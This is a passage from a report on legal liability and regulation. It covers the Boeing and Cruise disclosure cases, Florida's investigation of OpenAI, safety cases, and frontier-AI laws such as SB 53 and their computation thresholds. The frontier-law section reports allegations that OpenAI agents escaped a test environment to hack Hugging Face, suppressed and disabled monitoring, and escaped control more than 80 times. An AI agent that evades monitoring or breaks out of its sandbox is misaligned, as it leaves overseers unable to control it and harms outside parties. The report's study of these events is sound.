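Boeing had admitted to a deception, but a jury acquitted Forkner, the man alleged to have carried it out. The two results are legally compatible because Boeing's admission did not bind him and the charges were different. But the admission had not been tested at trial, and it had advantages for Boeing. The agreement noted that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct, and that other Boeing staff had told different FAA officials about the expansion of MCAS. The FAA therefore had a problem similar to GM's, in that the people who knew the facts were not the ones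 making the decision.

In January 2024, two days before Boeing's agreement with prosecutors was due to expire, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. That May, prosecutors decided that Boeing had breached the agreement by not setting up an adequate compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms in December 2024. In May 2025 the government agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid or invested about $1.1 billion. Judge O'Connor dismissed the charge that November, though he said he did not think the deal served the public interest, and victims' families asked an appeals court to revive the case.

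### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by GM, got into trouble for omitting details from its account of a crash. On the night of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over with the woman still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

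More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day, according to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise commissioned and published. Cruise's staff planned to play a video and let it "speak for itself", so they never mentioned the dragging aloud. In three meetings, connection problems probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly or in full. Two people quoted in Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024) said the dragging was easy to miss even when the video did play.

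Cruise also had to file a written report with NHTSA within a day. The form called for a description of events before, during and after the crash. NHTSA's *Consent Order* records that Cruise's report omitted the dragging, as did the update due on the tenth day. Cruise first described the dragging in a report on 3 November, although it had sent NHTSA the full video showing it on 3 October.

| Authority | How the case ended | What Cruise paid |
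|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | Settlement, June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | Consent order, September 2024 | $1.5 million |
| Federal prosecutors | Deferred prosecution agreement, November 2024 | $500,000 |

California regulators based a penalty against Cruise on the number of days it withheld information. A Cruise employee telephoned the California Public Utilities Commission on 3 October and did not mention the dragging. The commission's staff demanded the video two days later and received it on 19 October. In the *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling* (2023), officials counted 15 days of withheld information. Cruise offered $75,000, and the commission asked why it should not pay the daily maximum of $7,500 for all 15 days, or $112,500. Claims Journal (2024) reports that Cruise eventually paid the larger amount.

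Each authority needed different proof of what Cruise knew or intended. Under California's rule, a company can mislead the commission by omitting an essential fact, even if it did not intend to. NHTSA's reporting order required a complete account, and the agency asserted that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed both reports. Cruise settled through a consent order without admitting this. The criminal charge was the most serious because it alleged that Cruise filed a false record intending to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. Cruise admitted that charge, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

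Ten months earlier, Quinn Emanuel had interviewed 88 people, reviewed more than 200,000 documents, and concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. That finding rested largely on the meetings, where staff had at least tried to show the video, while the charge concerned the written report. Cruise may also have admitted more than a jury would have found, because a $500,000 fine was cheaper than a trial.

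None of these penalties required proof that the car was defective. NHTSA examined that question in a separate investigation, which it opened on 16 October after receiving two mandatory reports of crashes involving pedestrians and finding two public reports of Cruise cars moving too close to people in crosswalks. Cruise recalled its software in November, and NHTSA later closed the investigation.

The penalties came to about $2.1 million, which is small for a company of Cruise's size. California's Department of Motor Vehicles hurt the company far more by suspending its driverless permits on 24 October, partly over the missing information. Cruise then stopped driving nationwide, and its chief executive left.

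### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

On 21 April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University a year earlier. Uthmeier said the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, had asked ChatGPT which gun and ammunition to use and when the campus would be busiest, according to NPR's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). OpenAI says the chatbot gave factual answers that anyone could find online and did not encourage anything illegal.

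*Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) cites Florida's law on accomplices as the legal basis for the investigation. Under that law, anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, it would face murder charges.

That comparison leaves out intent, the hardest element to prove. Florida's standard jury instructions require an accomplice to have a conscious intent that the crime be committed. A chatbot is not a legal person, so prosecutors would have to show that someone at OpenAI had that intent, and nothing made public suggests that anyone there wanted the shooting to happen. Manslaughter by culpable negligence, which requires reckless disregard for life, seems to fit better. Prosecutors would still have to prove that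 OpenAI's conduct caused the deaths, even though Ikner is accused of choosing to kill and could have found the same facts elsewhere.

Uthmeier has acknowledged that the investigation is in uncharted territory and that OpenAI may not be criminally liable. He told reporters that his office would look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what". "Knew" refers to actual knowledge, while "should have done" describes negligence, which would not be enough for murder.

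The first subpoenas asked for these records:

- every policy and training document since March 2024 on users' threats to themselves or others, and on reporting crimes to the police, with the dates of any changes;
- organisation charts for three dates, the last being the day of the shooting, and a list of everyone working on ChatGPT;
- OpenAI's public statements about the shooting.

These records can show what OpenAI's rules were, when they changed and who was responsible. They are a sensible first step because investigators can use them to decide whose messages to demand next. A policy on threats would prove only that OpenAI had foreseen the general problem. To show knowledge of Ikner's plans, prosecutors would need evidence that someone read his messages before the attack. OpenAI says it identified his account after learning of the shooting (WPTV, *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after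 ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting*). A lawyer for one victim's family claims the company had already identified him as a potential risk (FOX 35 Orlando, *Florida attorney general probes OpenAI over alleged risks to minors*). Records of flags on his account should settle the disagreement.

Florida soon widened the investigation to a second killing, at the University of South Florida, whose suspect had also used ChatGPT, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026). In June the state brought a separate civil suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman. The suit accuses them of knowingly releasing an unsafe product, and in September Uthmeier asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*.

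The criminal investigation was still under way on 8 September, when Uthmeier called for new penalties for companies whose chatbots help people commit crimes (Rohrer, 2026, *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*). His request suggests that existing law may not cover OpenAI's conduct. Florida had announced no criminal charges against the company by early December. Victims' families and survivors have brought their own suits, which OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss in November (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

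### What regulators see and what jurors hear

Regulators can gather and consider evidence more freely than courts can. NHTSA could consider other Cruise crashes without first showing that they were substantially similar. It could also require the company to report every 90 days on its mileage, software updates and traffic violations. In *Benavides*, jurors heard about a few earlier Autopilot crashes only after long arguments over whether the judge should admit that evidence.

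Jurors hear opposing lawyers question the company's witnesses. Regulators often settle before anyone questions those witnesses in public, so no opponent challenged the admissions in the GM and Boeing agreements. Private lawyers can also find what a regulator has missed. An engineer working for the Melton family's lawyer compared ignition switches from different years and found that GM had changed the switch without changing its part number. This helped to explain why later cars had fewer failures, which had puzzled GM's own investigators and delayed their work.

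NHTSA had information pointing to the problem years earlier. In 2007 one of its officials proposed investigating airbag failures in the Cobalt, but the agency decided that the data did not justify an investigation. It also had a Wisconsin police report from that year suggesting that the ignition switch's position had kept the airbags from inflating in a fatal crash. An agency that receives thousands of reports, like a company with thousands of memos, can struggle to recognize which ones are important.

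Much of a regulator's data comes from the company under investigation. Suppose two companies each make a drug pump used by a million patients, and each company's pumps cause 100 overdoses a year. One company searches its complaints carefully and reports 90 overdoses, while the other searches less carefully and reports 30. The careful company appears three times as dangerous and may be investigated first. If the regulator never audits the reports, it gives both companies a reason to search less.

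Regulators can reduce this risk by demanding raw records as well as summaries, and by checking them against outside sources. The video corrected Cruise's written account, and a street camera or a witness might have done the same. With a chatbot, the only outside record may be the user's copy of the conversation. Florida could test the current version of ChatGPT with Ikner's questions. But probably only OpenAI has the version he used, the flags on his account, and the messages of other users who asked similar things and hurt nobody. Investigators need those other messages to tell whether his should have stood out.

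## Writing rules when no reliable test exists

NHTSA could penalise Cruise for an incomplete crash report because, two years earlier, the agency had ordered companies testing automated cars to report crashes. A rule written before an accident can therefore determine what evidence will exist afterwards. But the people writing the rule may not know which accidents to expect from a new product.

### Collingridge's dilemma

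David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this problem in 1980: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies*). By the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. In 1908, for example, changing how people built and used cars would have been easy, but nobody could predict the air pollution cars would cause.

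*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains why regulators learn about harms late. A new technology is still changing, and its harmful effects become evident only as companies deploy it widely and people come to depend on it. A regulator that wrote rules for insulin pumps before any were sold might have required tests for leaks and flat batteries but overlooked failures in hot weather. Ten years later it would know about the heat problem, but a million patients might depend on the pumps.

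Software eases the dilemma in one way, because a company can correct a known fault overnight. But each update can also introduce an unknown fault, so the period of ignorance starts again.

### Three kinds of rule

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a company's work that they target.

| Kind of rule | What it controls | A version for the insulin pump | What the regulator needs to know |
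|---|---|---|---|
| Technology-based | The design or method | Fit a cut-off that blocks any dose above a set limit | Which design prevents the harm |
| Performance-based | The result | Give no more than one dangerous dose in ten million | How to measure the result |
| Management-based | The company's planning | Work out how the pump could overdose someone, and control those risks | What good planning looks like |

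A technology-based rule is easy to enforce, since an inspector can see whether a pump has the required cut-off. It works best when companies have similar operations and the technology is stable. If the technology changes quickly, the rule may require an outdated safeguard or not fit the new design, as OceanGate argued about the rules for submersibles.

Performance-based rules let each company find its own cheapest way to be safe, but they work only if the regulator can measure the result. No affordable trial could show that the pump meets a limit of one dangerous dose in ten million. The regulator could instead set a target for something easier to measure, such as a laboratory test score, but companies might then improve the score without making the pump safer. Or it could wait for injuries, but then the rule would prevent nothing until patients had been hurt.

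Coglianese and Lazer argue that management-based rules make most sense when results are hard to measure and companies differ too much for one design to suit them all. Meat inspection is one of their examples. American inspectors traditionally examined carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat plants to identify the points in production where they could control contamination, set a limit for each, monitor it and keep records. Inspectors can read a plant's plan and records and take their own samples. Some AI statutes take a similar approach.

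In return, the regulator gives up specifying how safe the product must be, so a company can follow the rule and still hurt people. "Good management" is also a vague standard, and a company may write a plan and then ignore it. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals required factories to plan how to use less of them, but the plans were confidential and the factories did not have to carry them out. Coglianese and Lazer note that compulsory planning can still help, because a company forced to look for improvements may find some that save it money. This helps little with a $2 million cut-off that only costs the company money.

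Management-based rules are the most useful kind for later proving what a company knew, because the hazard analysis they require records what the company thought could go wrong. Under a rule that requires specific equipment, such as a cut-off, an inspector can find that the equipment is missing without learning what anybody thought about it.

### Permission in stages

A regulator can also let a company introduce a new product on a small scale and allow wider use only as evidence accumulates. American drug trials usually begin with 20 to 80 people, continue with up to a few hundred, and end with several hundred to several thousand. If no one in a first trial of 80 people has a serious reaction, the risk could still be as high as about 3.8%, by the statistical rule of three. A final trial of 3,000 people with no serious reactions lowers that limit to 0.1%, which could still mean 1,000 serious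 reactions among a million patients. Drug companies therefore have to keep reporting harm after approval.

Trials of risky medical devices, such as a new insulin pump, follow these steps:

1. The company applies to the FDA, which can approve the trial, require changes or reject it, according to eCFR's *§ 812.30 FDA action on applications*, part of the US government's online code of regulations. If the agency does not respond, the trial can begin after 30 days.
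2. A doctor who learns of an unanticipated harmful effect has 10 working days to report it to the company and to the ethics board overseeing the trial (eCFR's *§ 812.150 Reports*).
3. The company must evaluate the effect immediately.
4. If it finds an unreasonable risk, it must stop the affected part of the trial within 5 working days of that finding and within 15 working days of first hearing about the effect, according to FindLaw.

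The 15-day limit makes it harder for a company to delay its conclusion to gain time, as a carmaker can with a recall. The equivalent rule for drugs, in eCFR, has only the 5-day limit, which starts when the company decides the trial should stop. Under both rules, managers can avoid stopping a trial by concluding that the risk is reasonable. If someone later sues, the records of that evaluation will help show whether the managers believed their conclusion.

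Experimental aircraft certificates limit who can get hurt. A builder who cannot yet show that an aircraft meets the usual standards can ask the Federal Aviation Administration for an experimental certificate, explaining what the flights are for and where they will take place. Early flights must stay over open water or sparsely populated land. A home-built aircraft typically spends its first 25 to 40 flying hours in an assigned area, until its pilot has shown that it is controllable and has no hazardous characteristics. It cannot carry paying passengers, and the pilot must tell anyone on board that it is experimental.

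These restrictions work even if nobody knows how likely a crash is, because they reduce L in Hand's formula. If the pump maker sends a software update to only 1,000 of its million patients at first, the possible loss falls from $1 billion to about $1 million. Even if P is 1 in 100, the engineers' highest estimate, the expected loss is $10,000. The regulator can then allow the first stage without settling the argument about P.

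When California licensed Cruise, it approved automated cars in stages. A company needed one permit to test cars with a safety driver, another to test them without one and a third to offer them to the public. It had to report collisions within 10 days, and the state could suspend a permit if the cars were an unreasonable risk or if the company misrepresented safety information. Companies also reported each year how often their test cars' software had disengaged. That figure was a poor measure of safety because a company could improve it by driving on easier streets.

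Staged permission works less well when a few copies of a product can do as much damage as millions. OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face from a test environment, so a limit on the number of customers would not have prevented the breach. For systems like these, the first stage has to cover testing inside the company.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR)'s *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* explains that operating a nuclear installation in Britain requires a licence from ONR. Licence holders must produce a safety case for any operation that may affect safety. Most licence conditions set goals and leave the details to the operator, according to ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)*.

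ONR's *Safety cases*, its June 2026 guide for inspectors, expects a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence. For the pump, part of it might read:

- **Claim:** The pump will not give a dangerous dose in hot weather.
- **Argument:** One sensor reads too high in the heat, but the software compares it with a second sensor and stops dosing if they disagree.
- **Evidence:** Hot-room tests of 400 pairs of sensors, and tests of the software with deliberately mismatched readings.

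Writing out the argument lets a critic challenge it. For example, a critic could point out that if both sensors read too high in the heat, they will agree and the software will not stop, so test results for mismatched readings do not support the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises an AI safety case that claimed a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, then went straight to the evidence without an argument connecting the two. For a model that can recognise a test, that argument would have to explain why its test results should hold in ordinary use.

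A nuclear safety case develops with the plant. It mostly states intentions and principles at the design stage, but needs full evidence by the time the plant operates. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can set hold points, where work stops until the regulator has enough confidence in the next stage. The operator must also review the case periodically, normally at least every ten years. ONR expects the operator to identify weaknesses in the case and disclose where it used AI to write it.

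Britain introduced safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The current rules, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015), also cover carbon storage and hydrogen production. The operator of a production platform must normally submit its safety case six months before starting work, and cannot start until the regulator accepts it. An independent verifier examines the equipment that could cause or prevent a major accident. The operator must record any reservations the verifier has about its list of that equipment, whereas David Lochridge's warnings about the *Titan* are on record because he chose to write them down.

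An offshore operator also commits an offence if it does not follow the procedures in its own safety case. The Massachusetts law had no such requirement, so a factory could ignore its plan.

### The Nimrod and "paper safety"

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance plane caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board. The plane's safety case had described it as safe, but in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave called that document "a lamentable job from start to finish". It had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

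*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes how the Ministry of Defence outsourced the Nimrod's safety case to the aircraft's manufacturer. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrod had no part in preparing it, and few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although about 40% of the identified risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft, had not been properly closed or mitigated.

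Haddon-Cave calls the result "paper safety". The people who wrote the safety case had set out to show that the aircraft was safe, so they did not look hard for reasons why it might not be. He still considers safety cases invaluable, but wanted them to be shorter, written in-house with help from the people who use the equipment, and renamed "risk cases". According to Feakins and colleagues, the ministry later rejected risk cases.

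A bad safety case can also mislead a court. Managers who signed it can point to its hundreds of pages as the reason they sincerely believed the product was safe. By contrast, a list of unresolved risks is strong evidence that anyone who read it had notice of those risks.

It is less clear how well safety cases work in general. Sujan et al. (2016) cite studies that found little evidence that safety cases are effective as a tool for regulators. The engineer Nancy Leveson has suggested that pressure from industry helped make such flexible rules popular. Wilkinson replied that British companies had found safety cases neither cheap nor easy, because they had to take much more responsibility for managing risk.

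Feakins and colleagues add that AI safety cases focus too much on release. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe mainly because of decisions its engineers made during development, and that a good test result cannot replace those decisions. A rule for AI developers should therefore apply during development too.

### Rewriting a rule step by step

Suppose a legislature begins with this:

> A developer must not deploy an unsafe system.

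Nobody can tell in advance what this rule prohibits. It sets a performance standard but no way to measure performance, so a court will probably decide what "unsafe" means after someone has been hurt, when hindsight bias is strongest. The rule creates no evidence, and a company can comply on paper by declaring its product safe. The legislature can improve it by adding six things.

**A trigger.**

> A developer must not test a system outside a secure laboratory, release it, or issue an update that could change its behaviour, until it has decided that the risk is acceptable.

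The company now has to make a dated decision before each of these events. If the pump maker sent out an update in May and has no record of a decision, it has broken the rule whether or not anyone was hurt. It could avoid the trigger by labeling the update "maintenance" or splitting a large change into twenty small ones, so the rule should count all the changes since the last decision together.

**A named decision-maker.**

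> A senior manager, whom the developer has named to the regulator and who has the power to refuse, must make the decision.

At General Motors, Anton Valukas could not identify anyone who had decided what to do about the ignition switch. If a rule requires a company to name a responsible manager, a court knows whose emails to read and whose state of mind matters, and has less need to combine what different employees knew. The offshore rules similarly require a company's accident-prevention policy to address the responsibility of its officers. A company could comply in name only by appointing someone who signs every document they are given, or by keeping bad news from the manager. To make this harder, the rule could let any employee send the manager a safety concern directly and require the company to keep a copy.

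**A written judgement before the decision.**

> Before deciding, the manager must sign a statement listing the most serious ways the system could hurt people, the likely range for the chance of each, and the evidence for that range. The statement must also include any important test the developer skipped and why, and any disagreement among the developer's staff.

A rule could require managers to record their estimate of the probability of harm, and their reasons for skipping any test, before anyone knows the outcome. An honest range, such as 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, would satisfy the rule. The estimate would show what the manager believed at the time, and the reasons would help a court decide later whether a skipped test was impossible, too expensive or unwelcome.

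The pump maker could still paste the same paragraphs into every statement, as happens in the worst safety cases, or have its lawyers write the statement and claim privilege. Requiring the company to send the statement to the regulator would make the privilege claim very hard to sustain. A manager might also admit in writing that the risk is enormous and approve the release anyway, so the regulator needs the power to overrule the manager, as the offshore regulator can.

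**A condition for stopping.**

> The statement must say what result would show that the risk is too high. If that result occurs, the developer must withdraw the system or restore an earlier version within two working days.

If collapses reach the pump maker's own limit and it keeps selling, a plaintiff has strong evidence of conscious disregard, so the company has a reason to set the limit too high. In the earlier example, about two of 1,000 patients would normally collapse over a hot summer. Suppose the pump raises the expected number to five. A limit of five collapses would then have a 56% chance of stopping sales, while a limit of ten would have only a 3% chance. The lower limit would also stop sales of a harmless pump about 5% of the time. The company should have to state how likely its proposed limit is to stop sales of a harmful pump and of a harmless one, so that the regulator can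 reject a limit that would almost never be reached.

**A duty to report surprises.**

> If a serious harm or failure was not predicted in the statement, or happens more often than predicted, the developer must report it to the manager within one day and to the regulator within ten working days. Both periods begin when any employee learns of it.

Each report would establish when the company had notice and show that its earlier judgement was incomplete. A company might try to avoid surprises by predicting every imaginable harm. This would be less useful because the rule also covers events that happen more often than the company predicted. The FDA's definition of an unanticipated effect in a device trial also covers how often the effect occurs. The rule is limited to serious events because a company could otherwise overwhelm the regulator with trivial reports.

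**A date for review.**

> Permission to use the system ends after six months unless the manager signs a new statement comparing the previous predictions with what happened.

Repeated reviews would show how well the company judges risk. If three statements in a row put the chance of a failure at 1 in 10,000 and the actual rate was 1 in 1,000 each time, the manager could hardly claim to have believed the same figure in a fourth. A company could just change the date and sign again, but it would be easy to see that the new statement didn't compare the previous estimate with the actual failure rate.

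The legislature should also set a date for reviewing the rule, perhaps after three years. By then the regulator would have hundreds of predictions, surprises and suspensions to learn from. If these showed that one safeguard clearly worked best, the legislature could require it. If engineers had found a reliable way to measure the danger, the legislature could set a limit and let companies decide how to meet it.

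## Laws that reach AI systems before release

California, New York and the European Union have put some of these ideas into law for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. All three require developers to write down how they manage severe risks and to report some failures. A developer can train, test and use a model internally for months before any customer sees it, so it matters whether these duties begin before release.

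California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in amended form in March, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can comply.

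| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | The same | More than 10²⁵ creates a presumption of "systemic risk" |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers above the threshold with annual revenue over $500 million | The same | Any provider of a model with systemic risk |
| Main documents | Safety framework, report on each new model, summaries of internal-use risk | Safety framework, report on each new model | Safety framework, report to the Commission on each model |
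| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff who work on critical safety risks | None in the act itself | Workers generally, under a separate EU law |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

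### What happens inside the company

California's SB 53 covers internal use most clearly. Under the law, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer's published framework must describe how it reviews risks before deciding to release a frontier model "or use it extensively internally". The framework must also cover the risk that a model gets around the company's own oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

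These summaries could be valuable evidence because they are dated records of what the company thought about a model that nobody outside had seen. The public cannot get them under California's public records law, but a plaintiff could ask for the company's copy in discovery.

A model still in training may not yet count as a frontier model under SB 53, which defines one as a model that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. But a company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past that threshold.

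New York's law closely follows California's. IRMI, which trains insurance and risk professionals, notes that an incident report must state whether the incident was associated with internal use. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amended act also gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules, so the department could clarify a vague duty without waiting for the legislature.

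In Europe, most duties depend on whether a company places a model on the market, which means supplying it there for the first time. A developer must still notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training reaching 10²⁵ operations, or of knowing that it will, so the duty can arise before training ends. The recitals exempt a model that its developer uses only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes most of the code for a commercial chatbot might fall outside that exemption even if no customer ever uses the model itself.

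### Which failures a company must report

SB 53 requires reports of four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their theft or alteration, if it results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of property damage;
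- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that about 700 agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI disclosed the hack, but SB 53 may not have required it to tell the state. Nobody has reported a death or injury, and nothing public suggests a billion dollars of damage. The remaining ground for a required report is deception, and an agent can break out of a test environment without deceiving anyone.

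Another episode looks closer to the fourth category. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Whether the law required a report depends on whether the agents used deception and how much they raised the catastrophic risk, and the company is the first to judge both.

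Europe's code of practice deals with hacking more directly. A company that has signed it must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, within five days of learning that its model was involved. New York's deadline is shorter, at 72 hours, but it applies only to events that meet the law's definition.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or is breaking the law, they can report it to the attorney general, a federal authority or a senior colleague. If a dismissed employee shows that such a report probably contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.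 A programmer who discovers a danger outside their job has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously, and must share those reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. If a rule like this had applied to the insulin pump maker, its engineer's warning would have reached the board within about three months. The board could not then have denied having notice, which would help a plaintiff seeking punitive damages in California.

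New York dropped whistleblower protection and third-party audits from the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The state's general labour law still protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety. The EU's whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 and also protects contractors.

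The American penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's limit for one violation. The Commission can fine a company that broke the rules "intentionally or negligently", so it does not have to prove actual knowledge. Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and IRMI notes that the RAISE Act gives private individuals no right to sue.

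IBTimes UK describes two claims in the lawsuit California filed against OpenAI in November, unfair competition and public nuisance. These older laws have no computation threshold and apply to a test as they would to any other business activity. California alleges in its complaint that agents escaped OpenAI's control more than 80 times during testing, a figure it says the company itself gave the attorney general. The state wants $2,500 per violation, which would total only $200,000 if 80 episodes each counted as one violation, so its request for a court order and the surrender of profits matters much more. No court has ruled on the claims.

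### Could Congress override the states?

SB 53 yields to any federal law that pre-empts (overrides) state law on the same subject. Congress had not passed such a law as of early December 2026. A December 2025 executive order directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous, but such an order does not repeal state law.

Two drafts in Congress would do more. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a House proposal that would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI systems. In exchange, large developers would undergo audits every six months by licensed independent auditors with full access to their records and staff, and would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe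 models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September on a Senate draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin, an advocate of stronger state rules, considers federal pre-emption very unlikely before the new Congress meets and difficult afterwards, and thinks a court challenge is the bigger risk. California's governor has recommended that the legislature, which returns on 7 December, let the state shut down a model in an emergency and place major developers under continuous independent evaluation.

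### Counting computation

Legislators like computation thresholds because a company can calculate before training whether it will cross one, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until the model exists. SB 53 counts the computation used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

The weakness of this approach became obvious on 4 December 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many of them far fewer, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The site's companion article, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, reports that some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capabilities.

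Those are not frontier models under California's and New York's definitions, however capable they may be. The word "most" means Anthropic may still have a larger model that makes it a frontier developer, but SB 53 requires a release report only when a developer deploys a *frontier* model. Anthropic publishes detailed reports on its models anyway, but a rival that trained just as efficiently could decide not to.

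Suppose a company uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations for a model's first stage of training and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. The total, 9 × 10²⁵, is nine times Europe's threshold but just below California's. An update that takes another 2 × 10²⁵ would make California's law, SB 53, apply to the model, even if the update barely changed what the model could do.

The gap will widen as training becomes more efficient. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2025 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2027, only just above Europe's threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, based on its capabilities or reach, and a company whose model is above the threshold can argue that it has no such risk.

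Anthropic has recommended since June that the American threshold for large developers drop to 10²⁵ operations. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects that this would burden smaller developers and help richer ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). His objection is weaker if the law keeps its revenue test, because small companies would still escape the heaviest duties. Sacks also compared the proposal with the roughly 10²⁷ operations associated with leading models. That figure fits poorly with what Anthropic has disclosed.

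IT之家 paraphrases Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that the Hugging Face incident fell outside regulation because the rules relied on a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. But McCandlish acknowledges that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data. SB 53 also defines an incident narrowly, so it might have excluded the hack regardless of the models' size.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that developers set limits using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after its first stage of training. A lower loss usually means a stronger model. In reply, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. IT之家 gives the figures for four OpenAI models on an index of general capability:

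| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including capability tests after training and direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. These tests measure the danger more directly, but they happen later, and a model may detect that it is being tested. A law could use a low computation threshold to determine who must run them, then base further duties on the results. SB 53 already requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the definition, starting by 1 January 2027.

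### The European exemption for research

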